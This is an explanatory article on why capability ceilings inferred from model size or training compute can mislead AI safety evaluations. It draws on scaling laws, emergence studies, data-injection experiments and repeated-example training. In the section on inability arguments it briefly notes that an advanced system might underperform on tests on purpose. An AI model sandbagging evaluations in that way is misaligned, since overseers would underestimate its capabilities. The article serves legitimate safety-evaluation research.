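# Why capability ceilings inferred from model size can mislead safety evaluations

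## How a model's size becomes a claim about what it cannot do

In AI safety, a capability ceiling is a claim that no AI model below a given size or amount of training can do a given task. The most important ceilings concern dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. If such a ceiling holds, developers and governments can focus their limited testing on the largest models and skip the rest, but if it is wrong, a dangerous model may go untested. Most of these claims are about large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, and come from measurements of how those programs improve with size.

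### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, and "model size" means the number of parameters. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a developer runs a large amount of text through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen task, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make answers like the good ones more likely.

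Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, a common design. These models send each token through only part of the network, so developers quote both the total number of parameters and the number "active" for any one token. A model can have over a trillion parameters in total and still need far less arithmetic per token than a conventional model of that size.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A simple approximation gives it:

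training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the active parameters. Chinchilla, which Google's DeepMind laboratory trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so Chinchilla needed the equivalent of about 3,100 chip-weeks.

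A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens uses about as much compute as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so a ceiling on size is not a ceiling on compute. Neither figure captures the training recipe, which is everything about training except size, including the data, their order and repetition, the objective, and the later stages. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case, yet they cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model may therefore become much more capable with little increase in its measured compute.

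### What the scaling law predicts

The link between size and performance has a standard formula, the scaling law:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. L0 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from having finite data. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting the curve. If α is one third, a model needs eight times as many parameters to halve the second term.

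Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the law to more than 400 models and concluded that the largest models of the day had been trained on too little text. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher. The work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget and nothing else. Developers now train many small models on far more tokens than the rule suggests, because small models are cheap to run.

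The formula does contain a serious argument for ceilings. If N is fixed and the data grows without limit, the third term vanishes but the second stays. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, take this to mean that a larger model can learn part of the data that a smaller one will miss however long it trains. They limit the claim to models "within the same training setup", accept that post-training can still instil the missed tasks, and note that the power law need not hold all the way to infinity. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that even at ordinary scales, the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly from smaller ones, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens.

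A more basic limit is that the loss L is an average over all the text. If one token in a million belongs to a worked chemistry problem, a model's average loss would be nearly the same whether it got every such problem right or every one wrong. In practice, developers can forecast pretraining loss from compute very well but success at particular tasks much less well, as *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes.

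### From a plot to a ceiling

Some tasks showed no gradual improvement. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They plotted each model's accuracy against its training compute. On a test of short arithmetic (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero. Accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model family. Researchers still disagree about how much of these jumps comes from the way they score the answers.

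A plot like this shows how performance changes with size under a few particular training recipes, since the developers of each model family varied the size and kept the recipe more or less constant. Each dot at zero represents one model that failed. Readers can easily turn the plot into a ceiling by drawing a line where scores start to climb and concluding that any smaller model "cannot" do arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also listed the size at which each ability appeared, such as 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and 175 billion for four and five digits. Out of context, their table looks like a list of minimum requirements.

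Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data or training might bring it to smaller models. Their own results already suggested this. GPT-3 and LaMDA became able to do the same arithmetic at sizes that differ by a factor of five. On 14 tasks from a large public collection, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. One group had found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

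Developers have also suspected a model's design when greater size was enough to fix the problem. GPT-3 failed at every size on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested a different architecture. A model of the same general type later passed, once Google had scaled it to 540 billion parameters.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

"This model cannot do it" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that someone tested the model and it failed. A stronger claim is that the model fails even after strong elicitation, which means trying to get its best performance through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The strongest claim is that nobody could train any model of that size to do the task, whatever the training recipe.

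What someone "can" do depends on which facts we hold fixed. The philosopher David Lewis gives an everyday example in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). Unlike an ape, Lewis had the throat and nervous system needed to speak Finnish, so in one sense he could speak it. In another sense he couldn't, because he had never learned the language.

Suppose Lewis scores zero on a Finnish test. That settles the first claim. If he still fails after a week of coaching meant to bring back any Finnish he had forgotten, that supports the second. Neither result shows whether a human throat and brain can produce Finnish, as several million Finns do. To show that they can't, an examiner would need either many pupils who failed under many teachers or some fact about the throat that rules the language out. Similarly, a failed test of a model involves one training recipe as well as one size, so it can't establish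 the third claim, which is about size alone.

The second claim has its own difficulty because elicitation comes in degrees. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at the amount of post-training enhancement a motivated bad actor would carry out. It acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve the model's score, and that how much effort is appropriate remains an open question.

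### Where safety work leans on size

The second claim may be enough for now if a developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. Open release, in which a developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, requires a stronger claim. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to structured arguments that an AI system is safe, uses the term "inability argument" for the case that a system is too weak to be dangerous even with every restriction removed. The system must fail at test tasks after fine-tuning and keep failing as people modify it later. One success proves that a system has a capability, but it is hard to prove that a capability is absent, because a better prompt may reveal more and an advanced system might underperform on purpose.

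*Safety Cases* offers two ways to account for later modification of a model. A developer can keep monitoring the model, which works only while the parameters stay secure, or it can forecast capabilities, for example from the relation between training compute and performance, and show a wide margin of safety. After an open release, the developer can only forecast, so an argument that began with tests of one model now depends on a scaling trend. This matters because *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that most early safety cases would be inability arguments.

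Any rule that sorts models by scale before anyone has tested them assumes the third claim, or a probabilistic version of it. A developer may run its expensive evaluations only on models above a certain scale, and a legislature may set a similar threshold for a whole industry, as the EU's AI Act does when it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Such a threshold also exempts future models that fall below it, although nobody knows yet how they will be built.

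*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the main reason for using training compute as a stand-in for capability. Governments would prefer to regulate by capability, but people often discover a capability only after training, or even after deployment, whereas governments can estimate compute before training starts. Heim and Koessler add that the estimate is inexpensive and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because cutting it under a fixed recipe generally makes a model weaker, while a developer could tune a model to score badly on a test without weakening it much. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, suited to a first filter for choosing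 which models to examine more closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes much the same view and advises against using training compute alone.

Size correlates very well with capability among frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 88% of the top models' performance to scale, up from 77% earlier. Among less capable models, however, the size needed for a given score has been falling fast. The same study found a 50-fold drop in the compute behind the smallest model to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found that the parameter count needed for a fixed average score on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year, though he grants that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

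The drop is uneven across tasks.­

 

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the best 2% of models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on hard competition mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models continued to score higher. When they plotted the mathematics scores of newer models against compute instead of parameters, the top-2% threshold moved mostly at high compute, which suggests that small models improved partly because developers used far more compute per parameter.

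Factual recall has improved least at a given model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models recalled no more than older ones with the same number of parameters. A ceiling on factual recall would have held through almost three years of new training methods, while small models exceeded the one on competition mathematics.

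## Rare tasks in pretraining data: the OLMo injection experiments

Huang and colleagues argued from the scaling law that a small model misses part of its data however long it trains, and they investigated which tasks it misses and why. If they are right, a ceiling measured under one training recipe can be sound for that recipe. But they also found that the size a model needs for a task depends on the task's frequency, meaning the share of the training data made up of examples of it, and a developer can change that share without adding parameters.

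### What more data can recover

A small model that does worse than a large one may only be undertrained. Huang and colleagues therefore compare how the small model would do with unlimited data to how the large model does with a finite amount. They call the difference "learnable via data scaling" if the small model would catch up, and "learnable via model scaling" if it would still fall short, in which case only more parameters can close the gap.

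The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how far more data can make up for fewer parameters. Suppose that both its exponents are one third. If a developer divides a compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, limited size and limited data each account for half of the avoidable loss. Unlimited data would remove the half due to limited data. A small model with unlimited data could therefore match a compute-optimal model with eight times as many parameters, because the larger model's loss from limited size is half as large. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters could in principle match a compute-optimal model with 8 billion, but never one with 20 billion.

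Because the loss is an average, this argument doesn't identify the tasks that the small model misses.

### A toy model with room for N features

To find out which tasks a small model fails to learn, Huang and colleagues built a toy model that they could solve exactly. Its input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. Each of its 32 tasks is to compute certain weighted sums of those numbers, and no two tasks share a sum. Each sum is a feature, and its strength is the error the model makes on the task if it leaves that feature out. The model compresses the input to N numbers, then computes its answer from those alone, with a separate final step for each task. N is the model's width, and it limits how many features the model can keep.

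Dropping a feature adds its strength to the error on one task, and that task counts towards the average loss in proportion to how often it appears. The cost of dropping a feature is therefore its utility:

utility = task frequency × feature strength

The loss is lowest when the model keeps the N features with the highest utility. A rare task's features are among them only if they have higher utility than the weaker features of common tasks.

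Take a common task with five features, of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25, and a rare task with a single feature of strength 1. The ranking depends on how the developer mixes the two:

| Feature | Strength | Utility at 95% common, 5% rare | Rank | Utility at 75% common, 25% rare | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, first | 1 | 0.950 | 1 | 0.750 | 1 |
| Common, second | 1/4 | 0.238 | 2 | 0.188 | 3 |
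| Common, third | 1/9 | 0.106 | 3 | 0.083 | 4 |
| Common, fourth | 1/16 | 0.059 | 4 | 0.047 | 5 |
| Common, fifth | 1/25 | 0.038 | 6 | 0.030 | 6 |
| Rare | 1 | 0.050 | 5 | 0.250 | 2 |

When rare data makes up 5% of the mixture, the rare feature ranks fifth, so a model needs width 5 to learn it. At 25%, the feature ranks second and width 2 is enough. A model of width 4 would never learn the rare task from the 5% mixture, however long it trained, although a model of width 1 could learn it perfectly from rare data alone.

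More data on the rare task can make up for a smaller model. In this example, a model of width N, up to width 5, learns the rare task once the task's share of the data exceeds 1/(N² + 1). That threshold is 20% for width 2, 10% for width 3 and just under 6% for width 4. Raising the share from 5% to 6% therefore reduces the width needed from 5 to 4.

When Huang and colleagues trained networks of this kind, the results followed the rule closely. In a version with 32 one-feature tasks, the tenth most common task needed a width of about ten, the twentieth about twenty, and so on. They trained some networks for a million steps, ten times the usual length, but the tasks that hadn't fitted by the usual stopping point didn't improve. When tasks differed in complexity, the order depended on more than frequency, because a strong feature of a rare task could come before a weak feature of a common one.

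The toy model's tasks share no features, whereas a language model that learns to add numbers can reuse part of that skill for bookkeeping or physics. A rare task that mostly reuses common skills should therefore need less extra capacity than the toy model implies.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule describes where training ends up, but the path there depends on what happens between one rare example and the next. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, uses the gradient to find the direction of parameter change that would reduce the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. If most batches contain only common tasks, most steps are based on those tasks alone.

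Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single neuron and two tasks that need it for different things. Each rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task, and each common example turns it part of the way back. After G common steps of size η, about (1 − 2η)^G of the progress on the rare task remains. With η = 0.01, 82% of the progress survives a gap of 10 steps, but only 13% survives a gap of 100, so the neuron has to relearn the rare task almost from scratch at the next rare example. They call this an "update-and-forget" loop. With two neurons, each can learn a different task, and the loop ends.

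Wider models avoid this forgetting for a related reason. The gradient comes from a model's remaining errors, so once the model has nearly mastered the common tasks, their examples barely change its parameters. What it has learned about a rare task then stays in place until the next rare example. A narrow model never reaches this point because it lacks the capacity to learn all the common features.

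If this account is right, the spacing of rare examples should matter even when their number doesn't change. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task from the toy model for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow models learned some of the task from each such batch but lost it before the next, while wide models kept most of it and improved from batch to batch.

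### Injecting new tasks into OLMo's training data

Results from a toy experiment like this might well not hold for language models, so Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training code and data are public. They trained models of five nominal sizes (4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters) on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They injected two tasks that were very unlikely to appear elsewhere in this text.

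Both tasks use 100 randomly chosen words, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these words and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two additional words that stand for "true" and "false", depending on whether the first value is smaller than the second. In modular addition, the answer is the word whose value is the sum of the two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models trained on half of them and were tested on the other half, so a model that had only memorised its training pairs would fail.

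The frequency of injected examples ranged from roughly a thousand in every batch to one in every ten batches, or from 7.8 × 10^-3 to 2.4 × 10^-8 as a share of the data. At the low end, a full run of 50,000 batches contains about 5,000 injected examples, one for each training pair. Huang and colleagues checked that this range was realistic by estimating how often two similar natural tasks occur in the same text, one of which is completing "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number.

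The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones and answered correctly on pairs they had never seen. On modular addition, only larger models with plenty of examples went from memorising pairs to applying the rule. On the comparison task, the researchers also showed that the models used the rule. They found a single direction in a model's internal activity that encoded the secret order of the 100 words. When they swapped in a different word's value along that direction, the answer changed as the rule predicts 96% of the time.

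The results at different frequencies matter most for capability ceilings. With about 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes were about equally good at comparison at a given level of general language skill. The larger models' only advantage was that they got there with less data. With one example per batch, the smaller models followed the larger ones for a while and then levelled off one after another, each at a different loss. They did worse than the larger models even at equal training compute. An evaluator who had only the second set of runs could reasonably conclude that comparison requires a large model. Ten times as many examples would have led to a different conclusion, though the task would still have made up only a few millionths of the data.

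Spacing also had an effect in these experiments. Huang and colleagues injected the same total number of examples on different schedules, from one example in every batch to 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones left the model worse at the task. So the data schedule can affect whether a model learns a rare task, even when the model's size and the content of its data stay the same.

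### Measuring the interference

Huang and colleagues then looked for the interference itself in three of the models, with 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. They injected 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and picked out the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task. They computed a reference direction for these neurons, the change that would most improve performance over all 10,000 pairs, and compared it with each batch's gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

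In batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model. Between injections it typically fell back towards zero. For the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely from batch to batch, whether or not the batch contained the task. The researchers then measured how much the part of the gradient that came from ordinary text overlapped with the task direction. There was almost no overlap in the 1-billion model (0.00008 ± 0.02), but in the 20-million model it was 0.10 ± 0.09. Ordinary text therefore moved the small model's task neurons along the task direction by accident, about as strongly as real examples moved the large model's.

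These figures fit the account, but they are weak evidence on their own because they cover only one task and three models, and the spreads are wide. Some of the difference probably arises because two random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions. A first-layer neuron has 2,048 inputs in the 1-billion-parameter model and 192 in the 20-million-parameter one. This effect is consistent with the account, which holds that larger models have more room.

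Work on fine-tuning helps to separate interference, much of which a better training recipe can prevent, from a real shortage of capacity. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model can learn a new task with almost no forgetting if it also trains on text it generated before fine-tuning. This didn't work for models that pretraining had already brought close to capacity, which could take in new information only by overwriting old information.

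### More examples in place of more parameters

An independent group had already found a similar trade-off between frequency and model size for factual knowledge. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into web text and counted how many facts the models could recall. When they held the share of biographies fixed and increased model size, recall stayed near zero until a certain size, then rose sharply past 60%. Many claims of emergence rest on plots with this shape, but here the jump came at a smaller size when biographies made up more of the data.

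Longer training did little to make up for a low share of biographies in the data. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the data. Each person appeared about 3,000 times, but the model recalled almost nothing about them. Models of the same size began to improve steadily once the share passed 30%. The explanation is similar to the utility rule. A model with limited capacity reduces its loss most by using that capacity for web text until the biographies are frequent enough to be worth storing.

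Gu and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. This frequency is proportional to about 1/size^1.15, so a fact must appear about 14 times as often for a model with a tenth of the parameters. A model with 410 million parameters had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. They therefore removed half of the biographies at random so that the rest would appear twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37%.

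In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo-2 models, a later generation, could identify which of two countries is larger. On natural text, the size threshold for this task looks firm. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned it, and through most of pretraining they favoured whichever country came first or last in the question. The 13-billion version learned it after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. The paper concludes that the two smaller models lack the capacity for the task.

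Yet in the same paper, a model with 163 million parameters, about a fortieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter model, learned to compare countries by area when worked comparisons made up 0.1% of its training data, though not when they made up 0.01%. The small model may have memorised many answers, because its practice sentences used the exact wording of the test and covered all the countries, while the OLMo-2 models had to learn the areas from ordinary text. Still, the 7-billion-parameter model's failure doesn't show that a model of its size is unable to answer such questions, only that natural text contains too few useful examples for a model of that size.

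### A small model beats Llama-3 70B on one grammar test

The widest gap in size comes from a study of grammar, *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026). It starts from the fact that language models do badly on a few grammatical patterns even after training on trillions of tokens. Each benchmark item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. One test uses pairs such as "It's himself that John admires", which is grammatical, and "It's himself that admires John", which is not.

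They trained GPT-2 Small, an old design with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text and then trained it again from scratch with 1% of that text replaced. The new text came from a much larger model, which they had asked for natural-looking documents that each contained the target pattern. About 3,000 sentences in all had the pattern. Scores on this test were as follows:

| Model | Training data | Score |
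|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | 100 million tokens of web text | 37.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 10 billion tokens of web text | 36.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 100 million tokens, 1% untargeted synthetic text | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 100 million tokens, 1% targeted synthetic text | 78.9% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | over 15 trillion tokens | 55.0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | over 15 trillion tokens | 49.6% |

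Meta's Llama-3 70B has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but performed no better than chance. Training GPT-2 Small on a hundred times as much ordinary text did not help either. Injecting the pattern at a rate of just 0.01%, or about 30 sentences, raised its accuracy to 72.3%, though it was trained on each sentence 20 times over repeated passes through its data.

The comparison with Llama-3 is uneven because Llama-3 didn't get the same practice, and the practice sentences followed the same template as the test. Renduchintala and Bhatia chose nine patterns on which the small model had scored below chance, and the other results were less striking. Eight of the nine improved, but two of those stayed below 50%. The ninth, which also concerns words like "himself", fell from 49.0% to 46.0%. It may need far more examples, or a larger or different model, but the experiment can't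 distinguish these possibilities. Scores also moved by as much as 11 points when the added text had no particular target, so the smaller gains deserve some caution, though the 42-point gain on the "himself" test is well outside that range.

A good grammar score also doesn't imply understanding. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on phrases such as "let alone". For example, "she can't lift a chair, let alone a piano" suggests that the piano is harder to lift. Models trained on about as much text as a child encounters failed every test of this meaning, and models generally learned the grammar of such phrases well before the meaning. Some models with under 400 million parameters learned both, so the size needed may be modest here too, but a few thousand well-chosen sentences might not have been enough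 to teach the meaning.

### What the trade costs

When a model lacks spare capacity, raising one task's frequency makes the model worse at others. In the worked example, a model of width 2 learns the rare task when its share goes from 5% to 25%, but it loses the common task's second feature, and its error on that task more than doubles. Gu and colleagues saw a milder effect: when biographies made up 30% of the data, their 410-million-parameter model lost about two points on general tests. The grammar study needed so little extra text that overall scores mostly held steady or rose slightly.

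How much a model gives up to learn a task should therefore depend on how much of its capacity the task takes up. A narrow skill with a few features displaces little. A task that draws on hundreds of separate facts and skills would force a small model to give up much more, and its size could still limit its performance even if the training mixture changed substantially. Narrow skills are the greater concern for safety evaluations. If ordinary web text contains few examples of a dangerous skill, the utility rule predicts that a small model will fail at it, so the failure is little evidence of whether the model could learn the skill from examples a developer collected on purpose.

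Huang and colleagues regard interference as one of several reasons larger models do better, along with what a network can represent and how efficiently it learns from each example. They also acknowledge limits to their experiments. The injected tasks are simple, with three tokens per example, and their frequencies were chosen to be close to those of tasks that OLMo learns anyway, so very rare or very common tasks may behave differently. They didn't test large models or over-trained ones, which are trained on far more text than is optimal for their size. Their 4-billion-parameter model was trained on at most about 45 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama-3 8B. The toy runs and the 70-million-parameter biography model suggest that extra training on the same mixture wouldn't make up for a model's small size, but nobody has yet repeated the OLMo injections at the training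 lengths now used for small models.

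## Repeated training examples: matrix eigenvalues with four-layer models

In the OLMo experiments, rare tasks competed with common ones for a small model's capacity. Models trained on a single task have no such competition, but Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, reported that small ones can still fail where larger ones succeed. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, got some smaller models past this apparent size limit by training them on the same examples many times.

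### How many layers the task seemed to need

Charton's task was to find the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. A symmetric matrix is a square grid of numbers that mirrors itself across its diagonal. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere has eigenvalues 3 and 1. An n×n matrix has n eigenvalues, and ordinary software finds them by repeated approximation.

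Charton trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict eigenvalues from examples alone. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, so a deeper model can carry out more sequential steps of computation. Each of these transformers had an encoder that processes the matrix and a decoder that produces the answer, and the layer counts here are for whichever was deeper. An answer counted as correct if its total error was under 5%.

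Every training example was a new random matrix, and larger matrices seemed to need deeper models. Six layers were enough for 8×8 matrices, but the best six-layer model reached only 25% on 10×10 matrices after 360 million examples. An eight-layer model solved the 10×10 task but scored 3% on 12×12 matrices, for which Charton needed 12 layers. This looks like a capability ceiling set by depth instead of parameter count.

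The same paper already contained evidence that the ceiling depended on the training data. When Charton mixed matrices of all sizes from 5×5 to 20×20, a four-layer model reached 100% on the mixture, perhaps because the small matrices gave it an easier place to start.

### Fresh and repeated matrices

Charton and Kempe tested whether four-layer models could learn to find the eigenvalues of 10×10 matrices without such a mixture. They call the total number of training examples, including repeats, the training budget, and the number of distinct examples the data budget. With a training budget of 500 million and a data budget of 50 million, the model sees each example ten times on average. Repetition doesn't change the parameter count, and at a fixed training budget it doesn't change the training compute either, because a repeated example takes as much arithmetic as a new one.

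The eigenvalue models had 22 million parameters. With fresh data, all five runs stayed close to zero accuracy on 10×10 matrices. With repeated data, 4 of 30 runs reached 99%. Three of those had trained on 50 million examples, seen ten times each, and one on 10 million, seen 50 times each. Even with repeated data, an evaluator who had trained only one or two models would probably have missed the ability.

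The result for 12×12 matrices is much weaker. Of 35 runs, only two began to learn, reaching 21% and 3.5%. Charton and Kempe write that problems which used to require eight or 12 layers "can be learned by 4-layer models", but their results support this only for the eight-layer task.

Even the 10×10 comparison includes few runs. If repetition made no difference and every run had a 4-in-30 chance of success, all five runs with fresh data would fail about half the time. Charton's earlier attempts with fresh data also failed, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the stronger statistical evidence comes from another task.

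### Modular multiplication and common divisors

In modular multiplication, the model multiplies two numbers of up to a million and gives the remainder after division by 67. Charton and Kempe trained models with 35 million parameters on 600 million examples each:

| Distinct examples | Average times seen | Runs above 50% accuracy | Runs at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
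| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All fresh | 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The models with fresh data answered 0 every time, which is right about 3% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0 of 30 and 22 of 25. None of the fresh-data models had learned the task even after 2 billion examples. By then, 5 of 19 models with 100 million distinct examples had reached 99% accuracy, having seen each example about 20 times.

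Training also failed with too much repetition, because the models memorised their examples before they learned the rule. Charton and Kempe studied this more closely using the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. They trained ten models on the same 200,000 matrices, varying only the seed. All ten stalled after about ten passes through the data. Six then began to overfit, improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones, and their accuracy stayed at about 2%. The other four learned the rule first and passed 95%.

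The third task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For most random pairs the answer is very small, so a model could get a high score by handling only the easiest cases. Charton and Kempe therefore counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a model could recognise. After a billion training examples, models trained on fresh data recognised 27 on average, while models trained on 25 million examples, each seen about 42 times, recognised 62.

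The best amount of repetition depended on how long the models were trained. After only 30 million training examples, the models trained on 1 or 5 million distinct examples were ahead, but those with 1 million soon overfitted and never exceeded 21 divisors.

### Two-set training

A small dataset speeds up learning but leads to overfitting, while a large one does the reverse. Charton and Kempe tried to get the benefits of both by picking a small random set of examples to repeat often and drawing the rest of the training data from a much larger set. They call this two-set training. If the small set has S of the N distinct examples, and the model draws from it with probability p over a training budget of T, then

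times seen, small set = pT/S

times seen, large set = (1 − p)T/(N − S)

For common divisors, the models trained on 600 million examples drawn from 100 million distinct ones. A quarter of the draws came from a small set of 50,000. The models saw each example in this set about 3,000 times and each of the others about 4.5 times. They recognised 69 divisors on average, more than the best models trained on a single set, which had used a billion examples. When the other examples were never repeated, the small set still raised the number of divisors recognised from 25 to 67.

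Two-set training also worked for modular multiplication. With fresh data plus 2.5 million repeated examples, 15 of 26 runs reached 99% accuracy, compared with none of 30 on fresh data alone. The settings mattered a great deal, though, and no run got above 50% with a repeated set of 1 million examples drawn a tenth of the time. On eigenvalues of 10×10 matrices, 9 of 105 runs passed 60%.

Charton and Kempe also tried to choose better examples to repeat, such as pairs of small numbers or pairs with large common divisors. Most of the chosen sets did no better than random ones, and some did much worse. The exception, a set that gave more weight to small numbers and rare divisors, beat the random set in three of the four settings. Its fastest run reached 60 divisors after 88 million examples, compared with 373 million for the fastest run with a random set. Models trained only on data with that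 balance, without a second set, recognised 91 divisors. So repetition helps even when the examples are random, but a better mix of examples can help more.

Repetition also helped only when repeated and fresh examples shared a batch, as they do in the standard version, which uses batches of 64. When Charton and Kempe put them in separate batches, models never recognised more than 15 divisors, fewer than with no repetition, and none learned modular multiplication. The models still saw the same examples in the same proportions. Charton and Kempe don't explain why the grouping matters. Perhaps a training step based only on repeated examples mostly helps the model memorise them, whereas a step based on a mixed batch also has to suit examples the model hasn't seen before.

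### Why repetition might speed up learning

One proposed mechanism concerns attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input token contributes to the result. Attention is sparse when nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The emergence of sparse attention* that models tend to learn such patterns suddenly, after a long plateau, and that repetition shortens the plateau.

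They worked this out for a toy task in which the input is a sequence of T random vectors, each a list of d numbers, and the answer depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn both which vector to attend to and what to compute from it. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector gets only 1/T of the weight and the model learns the computation slowly. Until it has learned some of the computation, attending to the right vector hardly reduces its error, so training barely shifts its attention. Eventually, progress on each part speeds up the other, and the error drops sharply. The length of the plateau before this drop is roughly proportional to T√d.

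Zucchet and colleagues then put the same vector in the relevant position with probability p. The model quickly learns the right answer for that one vector, which gives it a reason to attend to the position, and better attention then helps it learn the answers for all other vectors. In their analysis, this divides the length of the plateau by

√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 100 and p = 0.25, the plateau is about 2.6 times shorter.

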